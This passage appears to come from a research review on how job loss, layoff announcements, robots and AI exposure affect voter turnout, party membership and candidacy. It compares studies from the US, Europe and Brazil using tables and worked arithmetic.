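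In the poorer group, a large loss of income lowered turnout by about 7 points in the 2008 national election but by only 2.4 points in 2013. Among the rich, the effect grew from 1.9 to 3.2 points. Between the two elections, the comedian Beppe Grillo founded the Five Star Movement, a populist party that attacked the established parties and promised a guaranteed minimum income. Bellettini and colleagues think the party may have mobilised poor voters who had lost income, and they found that it did especially well in poor neighbourhoods with many such losses. That would fit the theory that hardship draws people into politics when a party offers them someone to blame and a remedy. But this compares only two elections, and Italy also went through a debt crisis between them.

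### Why the findings disagree

The studies differ in what they count as hardship and how they know who voted, so part of the disagreement may come from measurement.

| Study | Hardship | Record of voting | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aytaç and colleagues, US | Out of work and looking for a job | People's own reports | −7.6 points in 1982, −7.0 in 2000 |
| Österman and Brännlund, Sweden | Unemployment, or loss of a relatively well-paid job | Official registers | Modest fall, mainly among the young |
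| Azzollini, UK | Any unemployment since the survey began | People's own reports | About −2 points, not significant in the strictest model |
| Grøtting, Norway | Registered as unemployed in the election month | Official registers | +2.1 points |
| Bellettini and colleagues, Bologna | Large fall in household income | Official voter lists | −6.1 points in the second-poorest fifth, −2.6 in the richest |

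The American figure is the only one in the table based purely on people's own reports and on comparisons between different people. In Norway, comparisons between different people also showed a negative effect, but it disappeared when Grøtting followed the same individuals over time. The true American effect could well be smaller than seven points, though the Norwegian data can't be used to estimate how much smaller.

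The contrast between Norway and Sweden is harder to explain, since the two countries have similar institutions and both studies used official registers to follow individuals. Grøtting suspected the Swedish unemployment data. Österman and Brännlund had only yearly records, so they counted people as unemployed if they had registered as unemployed at some point in the year up to November and had no earnings in November, two months after the election. Grøtting applied the same definition to Norway, where monthly records let her check it. It missed 22% of the cases of unemployment in the election month, and 36% of the people it classed as unemployed had a job at the time. Using this definition in her own model reduced the estimated increase in turnout from 2.5 points to 0.9.

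So poor timing could hide a good part of a positive effect. But it did not turn the Norwegian effect negative, which suggests that unemployment really affects voters differently in Norway and Sweden, or did in the periods studied. Norway replaces a relatively large share of lost income. Sweden has had higher unemployment, and its voluntary, union-run insurance has become less generous. An unemployed Norwegian may gain free time without losing much money, whereas the lost income may matter more in Sweden and Britain.

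The Bologna results support this explanation. Bellettini and colleagues also cite a study of Norwegian lottery winners, whose participation rose modestly after a win. Lotteries choose winners at random, so existing differences between winners and other people are much less likely to explain the rise. If money helps people take part, a layoff's total effect on participation depends on how much of the lost income the state replaces.

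Grøtting's model adjusts for income, so it partly compares a person out of work with the same person in work on the same income, though few people have the same income in both situations. Her estimate of 2.1 points may therefore leave out part of the harm from a layoff. This probably cannot explain the whole difference either, since the effect was still positive when she used the Swedish model, which adjusts for age, education and type of household.

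The state of the local economy may matter too. The University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study* summarises Azzollini's earlier study of 26 European countries. People who had previously been unemployed were 9% less likely to vote than people who never had been. The gap was 13% in areas of low unemployment and 6% in areas of mass unemployment. This looks like the pattern Aytaç and colleagues found in America. The summary attributes the difference between areas partly to stigma, which is worse where few others are out of work.

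Selection could produce the same pattern without any stigma. When jobs are plentiful, the few people without one are likely to have other problems that also keep them from voting. In a slump, employers also lay off many habitual voters, who will go on voting. Grøtting gives the example of well-qualified Norwegian petroleum workers who lost their jobs when the oil price fell around 2015. If AI displaces engineers and financial analysts, it may similarly raise turnout among the unemployed by adding habitual voters to the group.

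Together, the within-person studies suggest that unemployment changes turnout by a few percentage points at most on average, and the direction may depend on the country. An effect of that size would change few votes given the number of AI layoffs so far. If all 208,000 layoffs in Goldman Sachs's count had happened to eligible voters, a two-point fall in their turnout would mean about 4,000 fewer votes across the United States. Even a very weak effect of fear could matter more to elections than the layoffs do. If fear of AI lowered turnout by only a tenth of a point among the roughly 160 million Americans who have jobs, there would be about 160,000 fewer votes.

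### Losing a job early in a career

In Britain, the effect of unemployment on turnout varies greatly with age. Among 20-year-olds in Azzollini's data, about 60% of those who had never been unemployed voted, compared with about 45% of those who had. Part of this 15-point gap exists because people who become unemployed were already less likely to vote. But when Azzollini compared the same people over time, a first spell of unemployment at age 20 still lowered turnout by about nine points. The effect shrank to 2.4 points at age 34 and was no longer statistically significant from 35 onwards.

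The usual explanation for why unemployment reduces turnout more among young people is habit. A 50-year-old who loses her job has perhaps voted in a dozen elections and keeps voting, while a 20-year-old may never have had the chance to vote. Azzollini found that the first spell of unemployment generally reduced turnout the most and that, among people under 35, the effect lasted for up to five years, long enough to affect at least one British general election.

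*Off to a Bad Start* (Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff 2017) had already argued that political scientists neglected the stage of life at which people lose work. It found that unemployment in early adulthood reduced political interest among Germans. According to Azzollini, unemployment before the age of 30 still affected turnout at 40 in their data. In the British results, however, turnout rises with age and eventually makes up for the early loss.

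These estimates are much less precise than the averages. In Azzollini's strictest model, unemployment lowered turnout among people under 35 by seven points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 14 points. Norway is again an exception. Unemployment in the election month raised turnout there about as much among people under 40 as among older people, and Grøtting got similar results when she included people as young as 20.

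The age pattern matters because the clearest signs of harm from AI are among young people, many of whom will never have had a job. Azzollini's data cover any spell of unemployment, not just layoffs, so they should include some school-leavers and graduates looking for their first job. If British experience is a guide, these people may not vote in their first elections, whether or not they blame AI for their difficulties.

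### Joining parties and running for office

Turnout may be a poor guide to more demanding forms of participation, and it would reveal little in Brazil, where most adults are required to vote. *Job Loss and Political Entry* (Barros and Schmeißer, 2025) instead examines who joined a political party or ran for local council. It links the employment records of every formally employed worker to lists of party members and candidates, which makes it possible to study choices that few people ever make.

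Barros and Schmeißer concentrated on mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses many workers at once, because the reason for the dismissal is then less likely to lie with the individual. They matched each laid-off worker with someone at another firm who had the same sex, age, education, wage, length of service and size of employer. Before the layoffs, the political activity of the two groups followed the same trend, so Barros and Schmeißer could treat any gap that opened afterwards as the effect of losing the job.

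Laid-off workers in Brazil were over 12% more likely to join a party than the comparison group. They were 6% more likely to run for the local council in the first election cycle after the layoff, and up to 28% more likely in the next two. They were also more likely to run for mayor, donate to a candidate or work on a campaign. These are increases from a low base. If 50 out of every 10,000 workers would have run for office anyway, a 28% increase means 14 more candidates per 10,000. In a country where voting is optional, the same layoffs could also discourage hundreds of people from voting, so the Brazilian results do not contradict the British or Swedish ones.

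Laid-off workers seem to have joined parties and run for office more for money than out of grievance. They chose parties of the left, centre and right, including the sitting mayor's party, and parties both with and without union links. Candidacies increased most among workers predicted to lose the most income, and in municipalities where councillors could earn higher salaries. In Brazil, winning parties also often reward their members with government jobs.

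Having time for politics also mattered. Brazilian workers could claim unemployment benefit only if at least 16 months had passed since their previous layoff. Barros and Schmeißer compared workers just above and just below this limit, who should otherwise be alike. Those who qualified took longer to return to work and were more likely to join a party or run for office. Among better-educated workers, qualifying raised party membership by 6.2% and candidacies by 13.0%. People used their time out of work for politics, which is the opposite of what Rosenstone's theory would lead one to expect.

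Workers who ran for office because they were laid off were better educated than other candidates, and more of them were young or female. They might give displaced workers a stronger voice in local government, but people who run partly for the salary won't necessarily campaign about jobs. Someone who only fears a layoff still has a salary and a full working week, so the two incentives that Barros and Schmeißer identified would do little to make her run.

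## Turnout in places where unemployment rises

When a large employer closes, most people who live nearby keep their jobs, but some of them wonder whether they are next. Studies of turnout across whole counties may therefore come closer to measuring the effect of fear of automation than studies of the unemployed do, because most of the voters they cover have not lost a job. However, a county's vote total does not show who voted.

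### Do bad times raise or lower turnout?

Rosenstone's 1982 article, which drew on a government survey about the 1974 election, became the best-known argument that economic trouble keeps Americans from voting. If he was right, governments that mismanage the economy escape some of the punishment at the polls, because the people with most reason to vote against them stay at home.

Burden and Wichowsky (2014), in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, reached the opposite conclusion from county data for 1976 to 2008, finding that higher unemployment brought more people out to vote. Closer races did not explain the increase, and Republican candidates suffered most from it. But Aytaç and colleagues point out that the unemployed themselves were still less likely to vote than people with jobs. Burden's explanation, in an email that appears in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Trump Has a Gut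 Feeling About What Covid-19 Means for 2020*, is that unemployment raises turnout once people see it as "a communal concern rather than an individual predicament".

Charles and Stephens got both answers from the same records. They collected county results for five offices between 1969 and 2000 and divided the votes by the number of adults. When they compared different counties, the more prosperous ones had higher turnout, as Rosenstone found, but prosperous counties also tend to have better-educated residents. To remove the effect of such differences, they compared each county with itself at an earlier election. They also compared it with other counties in the same state and year, to remove the effect of statewide candidates and campaigns. The positive relationship between prosperity and turnout disappeared, and for some offices it reversed.

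They then looked for changes in local prosperity that were unrelated to local politics. The 1973 oil embargo pushed up energy prices, as did the Iranian revolution and the Iran–Iraq war a few years later, and prices fell again in the 1980s. Counties that depended on oil or coal boomed and then slumped, while others in the same state saw much smaller changes. Charles and Stephens used these swings to estimate how jobs and earnings affect turnout. The table shows their results converted to the percentage-point change in turnout associated with 10% higher earnings per person.

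| Office | Comparing different counties | Comparing each county with itself, all US counties | Comparing each county with itself, energy boom and bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.3, not significant |
| Governor | +0.3 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| US Senate | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5, borderline |
| US House | +0.4 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| State legislature | +0.2 | −0.2 | −3.6, imprecise |

The energy estimates imply that in counties where oil and gas provided at least a fifth of the jobs, turnout for governor moved by about six points over the boom and bust, when the national average was 43%. The estimates for all counties are about a tenth as large. Charles and Stephens think those are too small, partly because the government's figures for county earnings contain errors. But oil towns in a boom are unusual, and the smaller estimates may be a better guide to how an ordinary county would react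 to a gradual loss of office work.

Newcomers could also have distorted the results, since a boom attracts workers who know nothing about the local candidates. Census data showed that most movers stayed within their own state, so they would still have known who was running for governor. Newcomers who had not yet registered to vote would have lowered turnout in presidential elections, which did not fall.

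Two of the three studies find that bad economic times raise turnout, but they disagree about why. Burden and Wichowsky believe that a bad economy worries people into voting. Charles and Stephens believe that people with less work have more time to learn about candidates. They followed 1,246 Americans across two successive presidential elections. Interviewers rated an average of 45% as well informed about politics, and having a job lowered the chance of that rating by about ten percentage points.

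Only the explanation based on worry would apply to fear of AI, because that fear doesn't give people more free time. Charles and Stephens object that worry should also raise turnout in presidential elections, since they are the most prominent. The objection is reasonable, but presidential elections already attract many people who skip other elections, so there are fewer nonvoters left who might vote out of worry.

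### How a county can vote more while its unemployed vote less

In a hypothetical county of 100,000 adults, all working or looking for work, unemployment rises from 4% to 9%. Turnout stays at 53% among unemployed people and rises from 60% to 61% among employed people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed adults | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Their votes, at 53% | 2,120 | 4,770 |
| Employed adults | 96,000 | 91,000 |
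| Their votes, at 60% and then 61% | 57,600 | 55,510 |
| All votes | 59,720 | 60,280 |
| County turnout | 59.7% | 60.3% |

The 5,000 people who become unemployed are seven points less likely to vote, so the county loses 350 votes. The extra point of turnout among the 91,000 who still have jobs adds 910. Turnout among the employed would have to rise by only 0.4 points to offset the loss. If unemployment lowers a person's turnout by two points instead of seven, which is closer to the British estimate, a rise of about 0.1 points would be enough.

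The same arithmetic makes it hard to infer how individuals behave from county totals. Turnout would also reach 60.3% if employed people kept voting at 60% and turnout among the unemployed jumped to 63%, or if nobody changed their behaviour and about 930 nonvoters moved away. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group totals the ecological fallacy. Knowing that unemployed people vote less than employed people narrows the possibilities, but in a slump they could still vote less than employed people while voting more than they used to.

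Incantalupo (2012), then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, combined individual and local data to get around part of this problem. He compared Americans who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election with those who lost theirs in the four weeks after it. The two groups should be much alike except in whether they had a job on election day. Losing a job made people less likely to vote in states with low unemployment and more likely to vote in states with high unemployment. He found no such pattern among people who quit, so more free time does not seem to be the reason. Aytaç and colleagues, describing his 2011 work, report only that job loss lowered turnout less where unemployment was high.

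His comparison group, people who lost their jobs in the weeks after an election, matters for the question of fear. Many of them may have known beforehand that they would lose their jobs. If that knowledge changed whether they voted, his estimates mix the effect of losing a job with the effect of expecting to lose one.

### When employers announce layoffs

US law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. The notice becomes public, so residents can learn about the job losses before they happen. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) links about 85,000 of these notices to county election results from 1996 to 2024. It matches each of 1,508 large announcements with up to four counties in the same state that had similar voting records and unemployment but no large layoff. The median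 announcement covered 206 workers, about 1.1% of the county's labour force.

Turnout fell by 0.14 percentage points after a layoff announcement, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for migration and changes in the population's make-up reduced the fall to 0.08 points. Comparing only elections for the same office gave a fall of 0.19 points, which was statistically significant. In the same data, turnout was roughly 0.1 points higher for each extra point of county unemployment. The announcement estimates hold the unemployment rate constant, so they come closer to the effect of the news itself. News of layoffs seems to discourage a few voters at most, while a generally weak economy seems to bring a few more out.

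The change in turnout was small because Republican and Democratic votes moved in opposite directions. As a share of all voting-age citizens, Republican votes fell by 0.32 points and Democratic votes rose by 0.18 points. A separate survey showed little sign of people switching parties, but after an announcement, turnout among people who lean Republican fell by 4.2 points relative to turnout among people who lean Democratic. That estimate has a wide margin of error and is several times what the county totals imply, so it is better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size.

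People who kept their jobs probably account for much of this change. The average announcement covered 1.8% of the labour force, or a little over 1% of voting-age citizens, and employers do not always carry out all the layoffs they announce. If laid-off workers had caused the whole change without switching parties, about four in ten of them would have had to start or stop voting. The studies of individuals found effects of a few percentage points at most, so neighbours, relatives and former colleagues must have reacted too.

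Hernandez Martinez and colleagues suggest that news of layoffs makes people want more economic protection, which Democratic voters already associate with their own party. Republican voters who want it may feel torn and stay at home. This is an interpretation, since the researchers had no measure of how worried people were. If it is right, the same fear could lead some people to vote and others to stay at home, depending on which party they trust to protect them. Layoff announcements outside manufacturing, which are more like AI layoffs, produced a similar shift between the parties and almost no change in overall turnout.

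### Registering to vote

In most of the United States people have to register before they can vote, and hardship might affect registration differently from turnout. For a master's thesis, *Recessions and Registrations*, Hurly (2026) counted monthly registrations in Ohio's 88 counties during the economic expansions of 2002–2007 and 2009–2020. Hurly looked for changes after a county's first layoff notice and after a sustained rise in its unemployment rate. Ohio closes registration 30 days before an election, so people have to register before the campaign is at its height.

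Neither had a significant effect. After a layoff notice, registrations rose by an estimated 0.013 per 1,000 adults a month in the later expansion, when the average was 2.0. Hurly concludes that registration responds little to local hardship. But the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.20, so registrations could have changed by about a tenth in either direction. Notices also record where a workplace is, and many of its workers may live in another county.

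People who had been too young to vote in the previous general election were a small exception. In both periods, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.009 more registrations per 1,000 adults from this group, an increase of about 5% in the earlier period and 3% in the later one. This seems to conflict with the British evidence that unemployment keeps young people from voting. But the Ohio figures cover all young people in a county, including many who were studying or working, and people who register do not always vote.

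Registration figures can also miss mobilisation, because people already on the rolls can decide to vote without registering again. Some registrations are only changes of address, so a layoff that makes families move could raise the count without drawing anyone into politics.

### When the voters leave

In January 2026 Tyson Foods closed its meat plant in Lexington, Nebraska, which had employed about 3,000 people. The closure put about a quarter of Dawson County's workforce out of work. Fewer than 2,400 people voted in the county's primary that May, compared with more than 4,600 in 2022, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Tyson plant closure hindered voter turnout in Dawson County primary election* (2026). Turnout fell from about 34% of registered voters to less than 19%.

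This large drop in turnout may reflect people moving away as well as residents withdrawing from voting. Josie Gatti Schafer, a researcher at the University of Nebraska Omaha, thinks about half of the workforce or population may have left, counting workers' families. If half of the county's voters had left but their names had stayed on the rolls, turnout would have fallen from 34% to 17% without any remaining resident changing their behaviour. The names do seem to have stayed, since the reported figures imply about 13,500 registered voters in 2022 and still more than 12,000 in 2026.

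However, it is unlikely that so many voters moved away within four months. Retired people had less reason to leave than plant workers did. The county also has a large foreign-born population, and the departure of residents without citizenship would not reduce the number of votes. Other causes were unrelated to the plant. Turnout across Nebraska was about 27%, the lowest in eight years, and the county clerk, Michaela Arndt, noted that more races had been contested in 2022. Gatti Schafer thinks some of the people who stayed may also have become more disengaged as the local economy suffered. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual voters, including those who now vote elsewhere.

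## Robots, imports and turnout

Robots are the closest precedent for AI because researchers can see how voters reacted when people lost their jobs to technology rather than to a recession or the closure of one large plant.

Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, compared two causes of job losses, industrial robots and imports from China. Both reduced household incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell in areas where robots spread and not in areas that competed with Chinese factories. If these findings are right, lost income alone cannot explain the fall in turnout, and something about automation itself may discourage people from voting.

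### Estimating where the robots went

The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, but not by county. Chugunova and colleagues therefore used the industries people worked in to estimate how many robots each of 722 US commuting zones gained from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. Commuting zones are groups of counties where people both live and work. A two-term president was stepping down in each of the election years 2000, 2008 and 2016.

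A zone's exposure to robots is the sum, over 19 industries, of

sᵢ × (ΔRᵢ − gᵢRᵢ) / Lᵢ

- sᵢ is the share of the zone's workers who had jobs in industry i in 1990.
- ΔRᵢ is the number of robots that the industry added across the country during the period.
- gᵢRᵢ is the growth in the industry's output multiplied by the number of robots it started with. It stands for the robots the industry would have added just to keep up with its output.
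- Lᵢ is the industry's national workforce in 1990, in thousands.

Suppose carmakers added 20 robots per 1,000 workers after the adjustment for output, and every other industry added 0.1. A zone with 10% of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0.1, or about 2.1 robots per 1,000 workers, while a zone with 1% would have an exposure of about 0.3. Economists call this a shift-share design. The shift is the national change in each industry, and the share is that industry's fraction of local employment. Because the shares are fixed at their 1990 level, a later decline of local factories does not change the measure.

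The number of robots nationally could still depend on American politics. If states weakened their unions, for example, firms would have less reason to replace workers with machines, and workers might also lose interest in politics. Turnout would then fall in places that bought few robots, which would hide part of any drop in turnout that robots caused elsewhere.

Chugunova and colleagues dealt with this by using robot adoption in five European countries as an instrument, meaning a variable that should affect American turnout only through American robots. Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden adopted robots earlier than the United States did. European companies don't buy robots in response to changes in American states, such as new union laws, so their purchases mostly reflect better machines. The researchers recalculated exposure using European robot numbers and 1970 employment shares,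 used the result to predict American exposure, and tested whether the predicted part affected voting. They used the same method for imports, measured as Chinese goods per worker, with China's sales to eight other rich countries as the instrument.

Carmakers use far more robots than most industries on both continents, so many of the highly exposed zones make cars or car parts. Even with the instrument, anything else that changed voting in those places, such as the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, could look like an effect of robots. The main estimates reduce this risk by adjusting for each zone's earlier dependence on manufacturing and its voting trend in the 1990s.

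### Votes lost to robots but not to imports

The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between an average area and a fairly exposed one. For robots, that is about 0.5 more robots per 1,000 workers. The income and jobs figures cover 1990 to 2015, and the voting figures cover 2000 to 2016.

| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
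| Household income per working-age adult | −$571 | −$765 |
| Growth in manufacturing jobs | −1.1 points | −5.7 points |
| Growth in other jobs | −1.2 points | +0.8, not significant |
| Growth in votes cast for president | −1.0 points | +0.6, not significant |
| Presidential turnout | −0.5 points | +0.2, not significant |
| Growth in votes cast for the US House | −1.3 points | +1.8, borderline |
| House turnout | −0.5 points, borderline | +0.4, not significant |

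Turnout as a share of adult citizens fell by half a point for each standard deviation increase in robots per 1,000 workers. The introduction to the 2023 paper gives the fall as one point, but that figure is the change in the growth of votes cast, which averaged 7.9% in each eight-year period. A one-point fall in turnout corresponds to one extra robot per 1,000 workers, or about two standard deviations.

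These falls are also relative to other places. Between 2000 and 2016, presidential turnout rose by 4.7 points in the average county and by 4.5 points in the quarter of counties most exposed to robots. Turnout in the most exposed counties rose less than it otherwise would have.

An earlier draft, *Robots, China and Polls* (Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues, 2021), measured turnout directly and found smaller effects of 0.32 points per standard deviation, or 0.64 points for each extra robot per 1,000 workers. The comparable figures in the 2023 version are 0.5 and 1.0. The two versions adjust for different characteristics of the areas, which considerably changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

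Chugunova and colleagues convert the effect into votes using a ratio of about 1,500 adult citizens per 1,000 workers. They calculate that each additional robot reduces the number of votes cast by about 13. (One percent of 1,500 is 15, so the 13 seems to come from rounding.) The United States added about 80,000 robots in each eight-year period, which implies roughly a million lost votes per period. In the 2021 draft, the estimate was 720,000.

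The national total is less certain than the local estimates. The method compares areas with many robots to areas with few, so it cannot detect effects that automation had on voters everywhere. If news about robots had brought worried people to the polls across the country, the comparison would not have shown it.

The contrast between robots and imports is clearest in presidential elections. For House turnout, the difference was not statistically significant. Chugunova and colleagues also say that import competition raised participation in House elections, but the evidence is borderline for votes cast and absent for turnout.

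### People who still had jobs

Chugunova and colleagues cite an influential estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one more robot per 1,000 workers eliminates six jobs. Six lost jobs cannot explain thirteen lost votes. Even if losing a job lowered a person's chance of voting by more than seven percentage points, the highest estimate for the unemployed, six job losses would reduce turnout by less than half a vote. Nearly all the missing voters must therefore have been people who had not lost a job to robots.

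Chugunova and colleagues looked for these people in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using answers from 2000 to 2016. They scored occupations by how closely their job descriptions resembled the text of robot patents. Some workers might already have changed occupation because of robots, so the researchers used each person's likely occupation instead of their actual one. They predicted it from age, sex, education, the region where the person grew up, and their father's job and education, following a method that Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig had developed for Western Europe.

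People whose predicted exposure was one standard deviation higher were 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted in the last presidential election (the average was 71%). They were also 5.6 points more likely to expect to lose their job within a year (the average was 9%). People who faced more Chinese imports in their own industry were no less likely to vote and no more worried about their jobs.

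This evidence that exposed workers fear for their jobs and stop voting is weaker than the county results. The analysis adjusts for age, sex, schooling and income, so the remaining differences in predicted exposure come largely from the father's job and education. Children of factory workers may vote less than children of teachers for reasons unrelated to robots, so selection could explain some or all of the 12 points. Chugunova and colleagues also did not test whether the people who expected to lose their jobs were the same people who did not vote.

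In the same survey, however, living in an area with more robots made people 2.2 points more likely to expect a job loss, whatever their own exposure, so some of the fear seems to have spread to neighbours. Living in such an area made no measurable difference to whether people voted.

### Layoffs that seem inevitable

Chugunova and colleagues suspected that people give up on politics when they think government cannot help. In February and March 2021 they recruited 835 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone read a short newspaper-style article about layoffs at a manufacturing plant. In one version the cause was labour-saving technology, in another it was competition from China, and in the third it was a company reorganisation. The table shows how the three groups answered.

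| Answer | Technology | Chinese competition | Reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 50% | 30% | 37% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| The company's management could have prevented them | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| Government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |
| Government should give laid-off workers financial help | 75% | 71% | 77% |
| Government should restrict imports | 4% | 22% | 7% |
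| Government should tax or regulate labour-saving technology | 11% | 2% | 4% |

Readers considered the layoffs equally damaging whatever the cause. But half of those who read about technology thought nobody could have prevented the layoffs, compared with fewer than a third of those who read about China. Chugunova and colleagues conclude that people threatened by automation find voting less worthwhile because they expect less from whoever wins.

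The experiment shows that people hold these beliefs, but not that the beliefs reduce turnout. Nobody measured whether the participants voted or asked whether they intended to. The closest question was whether it is important to always vote, and the average answers were nearly identical, at 6.33 out of 7 for technology and 6.32 for Chinese competition.

Very few people in the group that read about reorganisation thought the federal government could have prevented the layoffs, about as few as in the technology group. Competition from China was unusual because people thought government could stop it. The experiment may therefore do more to explain why imports did not discourage voters than why robots did.

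Readers were also not entirely resigned. Those who read about technology agreed more strongly than those who read about China that politicians neglect the problem, and they said they would be just as angry if it happened to them. Three-quarters wanted financial help for the workers, which gave them a reason to care who won elections.

Participants answered in 2021, after Donald Trump had spent years promising to protect workers from China and had imposed tariffs to do it. The last vote that Chugunova and colleagues studied was in 2016. Voters may have learned from politicians that government can act on trade. If so, their beliefs in 2021 would be a poor guide to what they thought in 2000 or 2008.

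The theory also has a gap. Chugunova and colleagues drop the chance of casting the decisive vote from the standard formula for the decision to vote because it is negligible, but they keep the full benefit of the preferred candidate winning. If that chance were included, pessimism about government would have to affect turnout mainly through a sense of duty or concern for other people, and the experiment found no sign of a weaker sense of duty.

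Another explanation is that imports and robots affected different workers. Imports destroyed factory jobs, while robots also reduced employment in the rest of the local economy, where people who work in shops or services might already have been less likely to vote than factory workers. Chugunova and colleagues reject this explanation because they find it implausible that workers outside manufacturing account for the whole effect. Yet in their own estimates for 2000 to 2016, robots reduced only jobs outside manufacturing, so the explanation still needs a proper test.

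### Where campaigns spend their money

Political parties might also have given up on these voters first. Chugunova and colleagues examined television advertising records from the 2008 and 2016 presidential campaigns. A one standard deviation higher exposure to robots was associated with $1.31 less advertising spending per household and about 1,100 fewer advertisements in the local media market, though the second figure is only borderline significant. Exposure to Chinese imports was not significantly associated with either.

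Areas with more robots also saw about 89 more advertisements that mentioned jobs together with China or trade. Campaigns there spent less on advertisements that mentioned jobs but not trade, and slightly less on those about social security. The data have no category for automation, so nobody knows how many advertisements mentioned it. Chugunova and colleagues suggest that politicians may have steered voters towards blaming foreigners, as Gallego and Kurer had argued. Or parties may find technology hard to campaign on, a point that IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace* makes in summarising the same review.

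Fewer advertisements could discourage people from voting, or campaigns could be saving money in places where they already expect few voters. Chugunova and colleagues favour the second explanation. Based on their figures, advertising seems to explain little of the fall either way. Each extra dollar of advertising per household was associated with about 0.11% more votes, so a shortfall of $1.31 would account for only about 0.14 points of the one-point drop in the growth of votes. In House elections, exposure to robots did not significantly reduce total advertising.

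Campaigns do more than buy television time, but the researchers had no data on canvassing or candidates' promises. Whatever its cause, the pattern could sustain itself. Chugunova and colleagues point out that politicians may restrict imports to please voters who worry about trade. Firms that can no longer buy cheaply abroad then have more reason to automate, which harms the people who have stopped voting.

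### Routine workers in other rich countries

Gonzalez-Rostani (2024), in *Engaged robots, disengaged workers*, looked beyond the United States and found that workers in occupations that could largely be automated were less likely than other workers to feel close to a political party, vote or join a protest. The gap was smaller among people with higher incomes and where unions were strong.

The figures below come from *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2022), an earlier draft of the published article. They may not hold for the published version, which seems to use a different survey. The draft used the European Social Survey for 23 countries from 2002 to 2018, while the published article's keywords include "ISSP 1995-2016" (the International Social Survey Programme).

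It scored each occupation by an estimate of how likely computers were to take it over, from almost zero for people who supervise firefighters to 99% for telemarketers and tax preparers. Moving from the bottom of this scale to the top lowered the chance of feeling close to a party by 7.4 percentage points, of having voted by 5.6 points and of having joined a lawful demonstration in the past year by 1.7 points. Being unemployed lowered the chance of voting by 8.3 points.

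Higher incomes and strong unions did less to narrow the turnout gap between workers exposed to automation and others than the summary suggests. Among the richest fifth of people, the predicted chance of voting was 88% in the least exposed occupations and about 5 points lower in the most exposed. Among the poorest fifth, it was 83% in the least exposed and about 6 points lower in the most exposed. Turnout was higher at every level of exposure where unions were strong, but the gap was only slightly smaller, at about 4 points in the most unionised countries compared with 6 in the least. Automation may also weaken unions, since Agnolin (2025), a doctoral thesis on Western Europe, found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to it.

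All of these results compare different people at one point in time. In Norway, unemployment seemed to reduce turnout in such comparisons, but not when researchers followed the same individuals over time, and the same could be true here. A telemarketer and a fire supervisor differ in much more than their risk of automation, and the draft adjusts for only some of these differences, including age, education and income. The draft also found that exposed workers were less satisfied with their own finances and with the national economy, and treats this as a reason for their disengagement. But the surveys measured satisfaction and participation at the same time, so they cannot show which came first.

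### Votes for the radical right

Some workers exposed to automation did not withdraw from politics. In work on Western Europe that the 2022 draft cites, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that people more exposed to automation gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. These people were also less satisfied with government and felt less able to influence politics, attitudes one would expect more from nonvoters.

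The two findings are compatible. If the exposed voters who stop voting are mostly supporters of mainstream parties, the radical right gains a larger share without winning anyone over. Suppose 100 exposed workers vote, 15 of them for a radical-right party. If 10 of the other 85 stop voting, the party's share rises from 15% to almost 17%. González-Rostani raises this possibility, and also the opposite one, that radical parties later recruit disengaged workers by attacking the political establishment.

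*Automation and political realignment* (2025) followed British workers from 1991 to 2008 and found no significant shift towards authoritarian values among those in routine jobs, although exposure to automation correlates strongly with support for the radical right. This gives some reason to doubt that these workers changed their basic outlook. The parties may have changed what they offered, or other voters may have stopped voting. Vote shares alone cannot show which explanation is right, because they depend on who stays at home as well as on who switches.

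### Factory workers and office workers

Robots and language models threaten different people. In the General Social Survey, the Americans most exposed to robots were more likely to do heavy lifting and forceful work with their hands, and robots spread most where factories employed many people. Language models write, summarise and program, so they mostly affect people who work at desks, who have more education on average. Educated people vote more. In the European draft, turnout was 9.9 points higher among people with more education than among those with less, nearly twice the gap between occupations at low and high risk of automation. An accountant who fears AI might therefore become less likely to vote but still vote more often than a warehouse worker who feels safe.

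In Britain between 1997 and 2013, the spread of digital technology was associated with higher turnout among highly skilled workers and lower turnout among workers with little education. If language models help skilled workers, as computers mostly did, these workers may become even more politically active. If the models replace them, the British pattern offers little guidance, because it comes from a period when skilled workers mostly gained from new technology.

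The older evidence is most relevant to clerks. The European draft used an index of how routine each job is as an alternative measure, and office clerks have the highest score of any occupation. They already belonged to the groups whose disengagement González-Rostani measured, and language models can do much of their work. The index is far less informative about engineers and financial analysts, whose work is exposed to AI although it is not routine.

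The best evidence so far on AI and American elections concerns people who may be gaining from AI. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) counts job advertisements asking for AI skills in each county and compares the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. Where the share of such advertisements grew by one standard deviation more, about a tenth of a percentage point, the Democrats' vote share was 3.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect was about 5 points in strongly Republican counties and 2 points in strongly Democratic ones.

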